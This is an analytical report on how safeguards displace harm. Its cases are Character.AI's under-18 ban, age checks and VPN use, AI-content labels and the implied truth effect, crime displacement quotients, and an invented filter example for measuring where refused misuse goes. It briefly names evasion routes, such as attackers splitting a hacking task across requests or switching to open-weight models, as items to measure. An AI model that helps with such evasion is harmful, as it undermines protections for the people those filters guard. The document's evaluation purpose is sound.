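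About one in ten of the US accounts created by March 2025 (2.1 million of 21.6 million) declared an age under 18. The states think many more belonged to minors who had registered as adults. If the new program also missed these minors, the ban changed nothing for them, which is a coverage gap. A teenager who claims to be an adult because of the ban is a case of displacement, and may be worse off than before. CNN (2025) reported that Character.AI had given under-18s a model less likely to show them sensitive or suggestive content, and had offered parents a weekly email about their teenager's activity. Teenagers who register with an adult's birthdate presumably get neither protection.

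In a hypothetical example, a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its program identifies 90% of the minors but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, so the service removes 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults from open-ended chat. The other 10,000 minors keep using it, but the service counts no minors there because its program classified them as adults. That count also leaves out the effect on the 45,000 adults, who must prove their age or lose the feature.

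KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character.AI has roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children. If the figure for children is current, about a sixth of users were still under 18 nearly a year after the ban, either using permitted features such as Stories or continuing to chat. But the figure may be older, since it is close to the number of accounts that had declared an age under 18 by March 2025.

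### What other companies and laws count

OpenAI also estimates users' ages on ChatGPT, but it gives likely minors a version with stricter content rules rather than removing open-ended chat. Adults mistaken for minors can verify their age. Keeping open-ended chat gives teenagers less reason to leave, but it also means they can still have long personal conversations with the chatbot.

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists California's SB 243, a New York statute and Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that restrict companion apps. The California and New York laws rely more on warnings and crisis help than on excluding minors. Both require apps to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks.

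As passed in 2025, SB 243 requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they have made. A fall in that number could mean that fewer users were in distress, that the app had become worse at noticing distress, or that distressed teenagers had moved to an app that ignores the law and files no report.

Other governments have focused more directly on keeping minors out. Italy fined Replika €5 million, partly over its age checks, and China has barred emotional AI relationships for minors, as Mehrotra reported in *Falling in love with a chatbot is now off limits for kids* (2026). A regulator that inspects age checks could find that every company it inspects complies, while teenagers use other apps it doesn't know about.

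### Where the teenagers went

There appear to be no published figures on where Character.AI's excluded teenagers went, so nobody can calculate a displacement rate for the ban. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, doesn't report visitors under 18 separately, according to Sherwood News. App download figures would show whether a rival grew, but not whether its new users were excluded teenagers, adults annoyed by age checks or people who had seen an advertisement.

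Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, acknowledged in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* that some teenagers might leave for platforms such as OpenAI's. Futurism quotes self-described minors who were sad or angry about the ban, or who blamed other teenagers for it. These comments are evidence that some users cared a great deal about losing the feature, but not evidence of what they did afterwards.

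Character.ai's bankruptcy makes its traffic even harder to interpret. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business in filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs, so a fall in use might have little to do with the age limit. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will wind the platform down if it can't find a buyer to keep it running. A shutdown would send adults and teenagers elsewhere at the same time.

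### Age checks on pornography sites

US states introduced age checks for pornography sites at different times, which lets researchers compare states with and without them. Louisiana was first, in January 2023, and 17 others had passed similar laws by early 2025. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied the laws' effects using Google Trends, which shows how often people in a place search for a term.

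They used a method called *synthetic control*. Instead of comparing a state that passed a law with one neighbour, researchers combine several states without the law into an artificial comparison state. They choose the weight of each state so that the combination closely follows the real state's searches before the law. If the match is good, the combination estimates what would have happened afterwards without the law:

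effect = searches in the state with the law − weighted average of searches in states without it

Suppose a state is about to pass a law, and searches for a site are at 100 there, 80 in state A and 120 in state B. An equal mix of A and B also gives 100, and has risen and fallen with searches in the first state for two years. After the law, searches fall to 45 in the first state, 70 in A and 110 in B. The mix is now at 90, so the law's estimated effect is a fall from 90 to 45, or 50%. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 55%, because it would attribute to the law a decline that also happened elsewhere.

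The estimate is wrong if something else changed in the first state at the same time, or if its law affected searches in A and B. The choice of dates and comparison states can also affect the result, so Lang and colleagues registered their plan in advance and ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the estimate under many reasonable choices.

Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than they would otherwise have been. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were about 24% higher. A VPN (virtual private network) routes a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so they can appear to be visiting a website from a place without the law.

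These results are good evidence of displacement, but they don't give a displacement rate. Dividing the second site's 48.1% gain in searches by the first site's 51% loss gives 0.94, which would be the rate only if people had searched for the two sites equally often before the laws. If the second site began with a quarter as many searches, its gain would offset only about 24% of the first site's loss. Neither figure includes people who used a VPN to return to the first site.

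Google Trends also measures searches rather than visits. It misses anyone who types in a web address or opens a bookmark, and one person may search repeatedly for a site that has stopped loading. VPNs could also make the fall in searches look larger than it was. If Google judges location by internet address, someone using a VPN may seem to be searching from one of the comparison states.

The 51% fall is also partly due to Pornhub blocking visitors from many of the states instead of checking their ages. Even adults willing to show identification had to go elsewhere or use a VPN.

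### Who uses the VPNs

The rise in VPN searches doesn't show how many children are getting round the law, because Google Trends doesn't separate searchers by age. Adults have their own reasons to use a VPN, such as not wanting to send identification to a pornography site. Some searchers may also never have installed one.

George Ford (2025) of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, also studied searches for "VPN" and "free porn" around the time the laws began. He argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may obstruct adults more than children. Search data can't establish this because it doesn't show the searchers' ages. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticises Ford's paper for repeating common mistakes, though the publication covers the industry that supplies age checks. Ford also warns that free VPNs carry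 security risks, which apply to users of any age. Someone who installs an unsafe VPN to avoid an age check may expose all their other browsing, and pornography sites would not count that harm.

The UK began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. According to Ofcom, the regulator, daily use of VPN apps more than doubled within weeks, then partly declined by November. These figures are better evidence than searches because they measure use, but they also don't show how old the users are. The decline suggests that a study covering only the first few months can overstate the lasting rise in VPN use.

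### How well the comparison fits chatbots

VPNs are less useful for getting around Character.AI's ban than for getting around state laws, because the company applied the ban everywhere. A teenager who appears to be in another state still has to pass as an adult. Lying about a birthdate is easier than setting up a VPN, so some excluded teenagers are most likely to go to the adult version of the same app.

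The inconvenience of an age check also depends on its design. Cranor (2026) surveyed 881 people, most of them recruited through Reddit, about whether they would verify their age to see R-rated romantic media. The method of verification affected their decisions, but assurances about data handling did not. An age estimate that runs in the background requires no action from most adults, so it should drive away fewer of them than a demand for identification, though teenagers still face the full inconvenience if the estimate works.

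People blocked from one pornography site can easily find another much like it. Other companion apps are also easy to find, but a teenager who has spent months talking to one character can't get the same character and history elsewhere. That attachment might lead some teenagers to give up on chatbots. It could also make them try harder to keep the character, by faking their age or using its description to rebuild it on another app.

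Losing the character may itself harm teenagers. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* reports a Berkeley bioethicist's warning that teenagers who detach from a companion too quickly could be at risk of self-harm or suicide. The four weeks of shorter sessions before the ban may have reduced that risk. Harm from the loss would count as displacement even if the teenager never opened another app.

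The risk to teenagers who do move depends largely on how the new service responds in a crisis. By mid-2025, Character.AI showed a helpline message to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. A rival that follows the California or New York law has to make similar referrals, but a companion app run from abroad or an open-weight model on a home computer may not. If the new chatbot doesn't make them, v in the formula for the displacement rate is greater than 1 for a suicidal teenager, even if the chatbot is otherwise no worse.

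A head count can be misleading here too. Suppose that 80 of 100 excluded teenagers had chatted for 15 minutes a week and stop, while the other 20 had chatted for two hours a day and continue at the same rate on another app. Only 20% of the teenagers moved, but they account for 280 of the original 300 hours a week, so if harm is proportional to time spent, the displacement rate is about 0.93.

### The case for age limits

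The example leaves out teenagers who haven't started using the app. Heavy users presumably begin as casual ones, and a 13-year-old who is blocked on a first visit isn't attached to a character and has little reason to look for another app. Displacement should therefore be highest just after a ban, when the people blocked are already attached, and lower among those who reach the same age later. An evaluation covering only the first few months would underestimate the ban's benefit.

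Age checks on pornography sites could help in a similar way. A child who follows a link out of curiosity may turn back at the check without thinking of a VPN. Search data are a poor measure of this benefit because a child who arrives by accident never searched for the site.

Another argument for an age limit doesn't depend on better filters. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps with experts from Stanford's medical school. Its report, *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), concluded that such apps pose unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. On this view, a teenager gains a lot by quitting companion apps but nothing by switching between them, so the way to address displacement is to apply the limit to every app.

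Anand hoped that Character.AI's ban would set "a standard in the industry". If rivals adopted similar limits because of it, the ban would have a spillover benefit that would not appear in the company's own records. Rules have since tightened, but much of the pressure came from elsewhere. Parents had already sued, and two US senators announced a bill the day before the company announced its ban, so it would be hard to show how much of the later change was due to Character.AI. The states also warn that a buyer of the company could reverse the ban.

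A law that covers every app avoids this problem and leaves users fewer places to go. The large rise in searches for the non-compliant pornography site may therefore support enforcing age limits more evenly. That is difficult when some sites are abroad, and it requires more adults to prove their age to more companies.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) doubts that the benefits of limits outweigh this drawback. Ambrose notes that US states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills and argues that many repeat approaches that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These would let teenagers keep using chatbots for schoolwork and give them less reason to leave, but the controls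 a parent sets on one app don't apply to the next one their child installs.

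## Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling some AI-generated content can shift harm to unlabelled content on the same platform, because people who see labels on some items may take the lack of a label as a sign that an item is true. If a platform puts "AI-generated" on half the fake photos in a news feed, belief in those photos may fall while belief in the other half rises. Evaluators who tested only the labelled photos would see the fall but not the rise, and would conclude that the labels worked.

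### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect*, a study of warnings on false news headlines. They showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational reader would trust headlines without a warning more once some false headlines carry one. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers check half of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, 50 are true, 25 are false with a warning and 25 are false without one. A headline without a warning then has a 50 in 75 chance of being true, or 67%, up from 50%. The increase is smaller when the reader assumes less checking. If the reader thinks fact-checkers get to only 10% of headlines, the chance rises to just 53%.

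In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no warnings. Everyone else saw six of the false headlines with the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, this second group rated the tagged false headlines 0.187 and the untagged ones 0.229, while the control group rated false headlines 0.220. The warnings therefore made tagged false headlines seem less accurate and untagged ones seem more accurate, but both effects were small, perhaps because the tag was easy to miss.

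In the second experiment, 1,568 people who share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw a prominent red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows how often people said they would share.

| Headlines | No stamps (control) | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
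|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

In the middle column, people were 20.1 points less likely to share a stamped false headline than an unstamped one. The control group shows that 13.7 points of that gap came from people sharing stamped headlines less, and the other 6.4 came from people sharing unstamped ones more. Without the control group, a platform might credit the stamp with the whole gap, even though nearly a third of it was harm from increased sharing of unstamped false headlines.

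The stamps still helped overall, because most of the false headlines had one. Sharing fell by 13.7 points on the 12 stamped headlines and rose by 6.4 points on the four unstamped ones, which gives a displacement rate of about 0.16.

It was reasonable for people to trust the unstamped headlines. They had read in the instructions that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines, and 16 of the 20 unstamped ones were true. But the same reasoning also made people more likely to believe the four that were false.

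Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, as the mathematical model had predicted, because the lack of a stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp because fact-checkers hadn't reached them.

### Labels on AI-made images

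Unlike a fact-check, an AI label describes how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Real photos and AI images can both accompany true or false claims, so a good experiment needs all four combinations.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,354 people in the US and EU for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). Each person judged 24 social media posts, six of each combination. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

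Labels made people slightly less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely than the control group to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photos. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

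The result for real photos is the most troubling, because labelling more AI images wouldn't fix it. The second group had perfect labels, and its answers about real photos did not differ detectably from the third group's. Even perfect labelling would not put an AI label on an old photo with a misleading caption. However, the researchers had described the task as spotting false claims, so people may have used the label as a clue more than they would while scrolling.

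Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested partial labelling. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

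Most of this rise was for real photos, where it was 0.024. The events in those photos did happen, so people's beliefs became more accurate, and the rise is better described as a spillover benefit than as the feared harm. For unlabelled AI images, the rise was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Even if that estimate is accurate, the rise would cancel out the fall only if labels covered fewer than about 11% of AI images.

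Two other projects disagree about the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, far more than either study above. It found that labelling only some of the AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts that made true claims.

By contrast, *It Works When It Works* found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. The paper's explanation is that labels imply unlabelled images are real, but also remind people that fakes exist, which makes them more suspicious of all images. These effects roughly cancelled out in that experiment but may not elsewhere, which might be why the studies disagree.

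### Text and video

Research on text labels has mostly measured a label's effect on the item that carries it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a message about public policy with an AI label, a human label or no label. About 92% believed the label they saw, but it did not change how much the message persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. If a label does not change how people respond to the message it is attached to, it does not reduce that message's harm, so displacement has no benefit to offset.

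*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reached a different result with a representative sample of UK adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same text without a label. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. This is some evidence against a broad loss of trust, but the study can't show an implied truth effect because nobody saw labelled and unlabelled items side by side.

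According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines in 2024 and found no spillover to unlabelled ones.

Lin and Zhang got the oddest result when 433 participants read science posts with and without AI labels. The label made correct posts less credible and, according to The Debrief, made false ones more credible. If this holds up, the label also did harm inside the boundary. I wouldn't put much weight on it until someone replicates it, since other experiments found that AI labels lowered belief or left it unchanged.

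Evidence on video is more limited. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies in which warnings about deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered media) made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because they couldn't reliably tell them apart.

### Real material with an AI label

Labelling systems also put AI labels on real photos. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had flagged images they considered their own work. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think humans had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered trust in headlines even when they were true or written by people.

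A wrong label harms whoever made the picture and readers who dismiss something real. A photographer with evidence of a crime could lose more from one wrong label than a platform gains from many correct ones. Researchers have had trouble measuring how much a wrong label reduces belief. In the third group of the image experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, only two of the six real photos in each category carried an AI label. Belief fell, as expected, but the change was not statistically significant, perhaps because so few real photos were labeled.

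An evaluation that counts only correctly labelled AI images also misses this harm. A platform could improve its score by labelling every doubtful image, which would catch more AI images but cast suspicion on more real ones.

### When partial labelling backfires

Suppose 2,000 fake images circulate and one person sees each. Without labels, people believe 40% of them, or 800. A label lowers belief in a fake to 25%, but the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabelled fake to 45%. In this invented example, the result depends on how many fakes get a label:

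| Share of fakes labelled | Labelled fakes believed | Unlabelled fakes believed | Total believed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 180 | 580 | −220 |
| 50% | 250 | 450 | 700 | −100 |
| 25% | 125 | 675 | 800 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 810 | 860 | +60 |

In every row, a platform that checks only labelled images finds that belief in them has fallen from 40% to 25%. But in the last row, the labels have increased the number of people fooled, and the displacement rate is 3. Pennycook and colleagues did the same calculation with their results and put the break-even point at about a third of false headlines.

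The example holds the 5-point rise constant, which is probably unfair to labels. If few images have a label and people know it, they should infer little from a missing one. The earlier reader, who thinks fact-checkers cover 10% of headlines, gives an unlabelled headline a 53% chance of being true. If that reader is right about coverage and never believes a labelled falsehood, average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to about 47%. Low coverage does the most damage when people think it is high. A reader who thinks coverage is 90% when it is really 10% gives each unlabelled headline a 91% chance of being true, and average belief in false ones rises to about 82%.

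Label coverage is likely to stay low for the images that matter most. Many platforms rely on users to declare AI content, which someone trying to deceive people won't do. Some AI tools attach a signed record of an image's origin to the file, but a screenshot removes it. Labels can also arrive late. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that the company's tag appeared more than three days after fact-checkers disputed a story, and until then the story circulated among untagged ones.

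Platforms could also label authentic images, much like the "TRUE" stamps on headlines. YouTube has begun to show "Captured with a camera" on videos whose file records confirm it. If people expect such a label, they may doubt real footage from anyone whose camera doesn't support it.

### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act could raise both the number of labels and people's confidence that anything artificial has one. The EU amended the Act shortly before these duties began, in a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the changes). The main duties are now as follows:

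- Since August 2, 2026, organisations that publish deepfakes must clearly label them. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, but SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) notes an exception for text under human review or editorial control.
- Since the same date, companies must inform people who are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot.
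- Companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this duty applied from August 2 to systems new to the market from that date, while older systems had until December 2, 2026.

Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. FEDIL also says that content published before August 2 needs no label. Older AI images can therefore keep circulating unlabelled alongside newer, labelled ones, and few readers will know when an image first appeared. Readers also can't see a machine-readable mark unless a platform or app displays it, so the share of AI images with a mark may be much higher than the share with a visible label.

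A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The European Commission says future enforcement will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the code. This would show whether companies label what they should, but not what people then believe about unlabelled content, which no official evaluation plan published so far appears to measure. Pawelczyk and colleagues, writing before the duties took effect, said the rules were not due for review until August 2028.

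By then a control group will be hard to find, since the rules apply across the EU at once. Researchers could still show people made-up news feeds with and without labels, as the experiments above did. But to learn how the law has affected what people believe in their real feeds, they would need measurements from before August 2026 or from similar countries without such a law.

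## How to choose and audit an evaluation boundary

A control group shows how much harm would have occurred without a safeguard. To detect displacement, evaluators must also count harm in the places it might move to. Criminologists have done this for more than twenty years with a formula that uses only six numbers.

### The displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe the *weighted displacement quotient*, which they developed to find out whether crime prevention schemes push crime into neighbouring streets. It uses crime counts from three areas, before and after a scheme starts. The target area (A) is where the scheme operates. The buffer (B) surrounds it and is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control (C) is a similar area that the scheme should not affect. With a subscript of 0 for before and 1 for after, the formula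 is:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control count removes changes that happened everywhere, such as a citywide fall in burglary. The first bracket then measures what happened in the neighboring area, and the second measures how well the scheme worked in its target area.

Suppose a company adds a filter to its AI model. The target is misuse of that model, and the buffer is misuse of the models its users would most likely turn to. The control is the same kind of misuse in a country where the company has never offered its service. In this invented case, monthly misuse falls from 100 cases to 60 on the guarded model and rises from 50 to 65 on the substitutes, while the control stays at 200:

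(65/200 − 50/200) ÷ (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.075 ÷ (−0.2) = −0.375

The filter removed 40 cases of misuse, but 15 came back elsewhere, so total misuse fell by 25. If a case does the same harm wherever it occurs, the displacement rate is 15/40, meaning that displacement cancelled 37.5% of the gain.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, explains how to interpret other values. Below −1, misuse rose more on the substitutes than it fell on the guarded model, so the filter increased total misuse. Between −1 and 0, displacement offset part of the reduction. Above 0, misuse also fell on the substitutes, which is a spillover benefit, and above 1 it fell more there than on the guarded model. These interpretations hold only if the safeguard worked inside its boundary. If misuse of the guarded model had risen relative to the control,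 the second bracket would be positive and the quotient's sign would flip, so evaluators should check that bracket first.

The result also depends heavily on the control. In the table below, the counts for the guarded model and the substitutes stay the same, and only the control's second count changes.

| Control before and after | Guarded model: expected without filter | Guarded model: actual | Substitutes: expected without filter | Substitutes: actual | Quotient |
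|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 160 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 65 | −1.25 |
| 200 to 200 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 65 | −0.375 |
| 200 to 240 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 65 | −0.08 |

In the first row, misuse was falling by a fifth everywhere, so the filter removed only 20 cases and added 25 elsewhere. In the last row, two thirds of the rise on the substitutes was part of a general trend. A good control is hard to find for AI because most services are available in most countries. If refused users can get to the control, misuse there will rise along with misuse on the substitutes and hide the displacement.

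If cases of misuse occur independently, the rise of 15 on the substitutes has a 95% range from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 38, so the same data fit either a small spillover benefit or nearly complete displacement. With ten times as many cases in every count, the displacement rate would probably lie between about 0.2 and 0.55. The true ranges are wider because real misuse comes in bursts, since one person may send dozens of requests. Cahill recommends treating the quotient as descriptive and notes that Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect displacement, not to measure its absolute size.

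Evaluators can use more than one buffer. Cahill studied crime around five public housing sites during their redevelopment, using one ring that reached 1,000 feet from each site and a second that covered the next 1,000 feet. The results consistently pointed to a spillover benefit in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee. For a chatbot, the inner ring might be new accounts on the same service, the next ring rival chatbots, and the outer ring open-weight models that users must set up themselves. If a filter pushes people only as far as new accounts on the same service, its owner can fix the problem.

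### What such comparisons have found

Most crime research finds that displacement is partial when it happens at all. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and a spillover benefit in 27%. One reason is that many offenders don't look for another target after something stops them. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would. That figure is the closest criminology comes to an estimate of s, the share of refused chatbot users who take their request elsewhere.

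These studies mostly looked for crime moving to nearby places. Only about 5% checked whether it moved to another time, and few checked whether offenders switched targets. Someone who switches chatbots changes tools rather than location, so the reassuring average mainly reflects a different kind of displacement.

A much larger experiment gave a less reassuring result. In 2016, Bogotá and a team of researchers randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra police patrols, better city services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found no meaningful fall in crime after eight months. Their estimates suggest a modest improvement on the treated streets and a shift of crime to nearby streets, and they rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

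An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, reports that police time roughly doubled on 756 streets, from 92 minutes a day to 169. To find displaced crime, Blattman and colleagues sorted other streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away, and those more than 500 metres away. They estimated that the programme prevented about 100 reported crimes on treated streets, but that total reported crime in the city rose by about 800. Taken literally, those figures imply about 900 displaced crimes and a displacement rate of 9. But the range for the citywide change includes zero, and the reduction on treated streets is not statistically significant either, so the displacement rate is extremely uncertain.

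The Bogotá study is more useful for showing how displacement can go unnoticed. Nearly 78,000 streets outside the experiment lay within 250 metres of a street in it, so 900 extra crimes over eight months would average about one for every 86 streets. Most earlier policing studies were too small to detect an increase that small. The typical study had fewer than 30 high-crime places in each group, and some looked for displaced crime only a block or two away. Harm displaced from one chatbot could be spread just as thinly across hundreds of other services.

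The type of crime mattered too. With direct and nearby effects combined, property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief with a lasting motive will move to another street, while someone prevented from committing violence in a moment of anger may never commit it later. If that is right, a filter should displace planned fraud more than impulsive harassment, and a single average displacement rate for both would be misleading.

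#### Bans on online communities

Research on platform bans is closer to AI because users can switch sites without physically moving. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit shut them down: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, which was for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Average daily posts fell by 55% in the first community and 73% in the second between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after. If each post did equal harm, the displacement rates would be about 0.45 and 0.27.

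Some posts did more harm than others. Among posts in the Trump community that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase. But the community also mentioned those targets less often, so it is unclear whether the average post became more harmful. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

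Members of the new sites posted more per person than members of the old communities because committed members moved and casual ones dropped out. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the ban made people angrier or more active. When the researchers matched usernames across sites, they found that the matched users in the Trump community had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, against 37 for everyone there, and that most of the heaviest posters became less active after the move. An evaluator who compares a chatbot's remaining users with those of a rival could similarly mistake a difference in who uses each one for a change in users' behavior.

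Shutting down a whole site worked less well. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline for about six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing data from more than 112,000 Americans and found that similar sites such as Gab and Rumble grew, and that total activity on fringe sites rose while Parler was offline. Some of that rise may reflect interest in the attack itself, but the finding in the title is still evidence that Parler's users replaced their activity there with activity on other fringe sites.

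Other bans have reduced harm beyond the places where they applied. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) reports that activity in r/exredpill, a forum for people leaving anti-feminist communities, rose after Reddit banned two such communities. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banning individuals reduced the attention they received online overall, though it also cites research in which people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab.

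One explanation for the differences is that people lost different things. A Reddit community can't easily take its audience and newcomers with it, whereas Parler's users had similar sites ready to join. Someone refused by a chatbot is probably more like a Parler user, since other chatbots already exist and writing code or a scam message doesn't require an audience.

#### Carbon leakage

Leakage is hard to measure without an experiment. In climate policy, no one can assign carbon taxes to countries at random, so researchers often estimate leakage with economic models, and their estimates depend on what they assume about trade. This helps explain why the leakage rates that the IPCC cited from a single model vary widely. Leakage from a safeguard that every AI company adopted at once would be hard to measure for the same reason. The EU responds to leakage by charging importers of some goods,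 such as steel and cement, for the emissions from making them. The equivalent for AI would be to hold every service sold in a market to the same standard, wherever its developer is based.

### Choosing the boundary

Counting harm everywhere avoids missing displaced harm, but it can hide the effect that evaluators are looking for. What Works Growth's *Investment zones and the problem of displacement* describes this trade-off for tax breaks that attract businesses to one area. Evaluators miss firms that moved from farther away if they draw the surrounding area too tightly, but if they draw it too widely, they can't distinguish the zone's effect from everything else happening in the region. Similarly, evaluators won't be able to detect the effect of a filter that prevents 40 cases of misuse if the boundary contains 100,000 cases and the monthly count varies by several hundred through chance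 alone.

A better approach is to widen the boundary only where doing so could change a decision:

1. Name the harm and the people who bear it.
2. List what a blocked person or model could do next.
3. Rank those routes by how much harm each could add.
4. Measure the routes in that order, and stop once the remaining ones could not change the decision.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a filter to stop its AI model from writing code for breaking into computers. The harm is the break-ins themselves, which affect organisations and their customers, most of whom have never used the model. The company estimates that the filter prevents 100 break-ins a year by people who would have used the model's code directly. The filter is expensive to run and annoys the company's own customers, so the company will keep it only if it prevents at least 30 break-ins a year after counting harm elsewhere.

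For the second step, it helps to ask people who know how attackers work, and people whom the filter has wrongly refused. An attacker could use an open-weight model, split the task into innocent-looking parts, try a rival chatbot, buy ready-made tools or ask an acquaintance. A defender who gets a refusal may take longer to fix a flaw, which also leads to break-ins. The company gives each route a range that it believes is generous, ranks the routes by the top of the range and starts measuring:

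| What happens after a refusal | Break-ins it might add per year | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an open-weight model | 10 to 40 | 20 |
| Attacker splits the task on the same model | 5 to 30 | 12 |
| Defender fixes a flaw later | 2 to 25 | 8 |
| Attacker uses a rival chatbot | 5 to 15 | – |
| Attacker buys tools | 0 to 6 | – |
| Attacker gets help from a person | 0 to 2 | – |

Before any measurement, the routes could add between 22 and 118 break-ins a year. On balance, the filter might therefore prevent as many as 78 or cause as many as 18, so the company can't decide. After the first three measurements, the company knows of 40 added break-ins, and the other routes could add between 5 and 23 more. The filter therefore prevents between 37 and 55 on balance. That whole range is above 30, so the company can stop measuring. It doesn't need to measure what happens on rival chatbots,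 even though most people would think of that route first.

If the open-weight route had added 30 break-ins instead of 20, the filter would prevent between 27 and 45. That range includes 30, so the company would have to measure rival chatbots next.

The method depends on the accuracy of its ranges. The worst case is 37 and the threshold is 30, so a route nobody had listed would overturn the decision if it added more than 7 break-ins. The first three measurements also have errors. With a margin this small, a company might reasonably measure another route anyway. For severe harms, it should allow a much larger margin, because one overlooked route could do more damage than all the others together.

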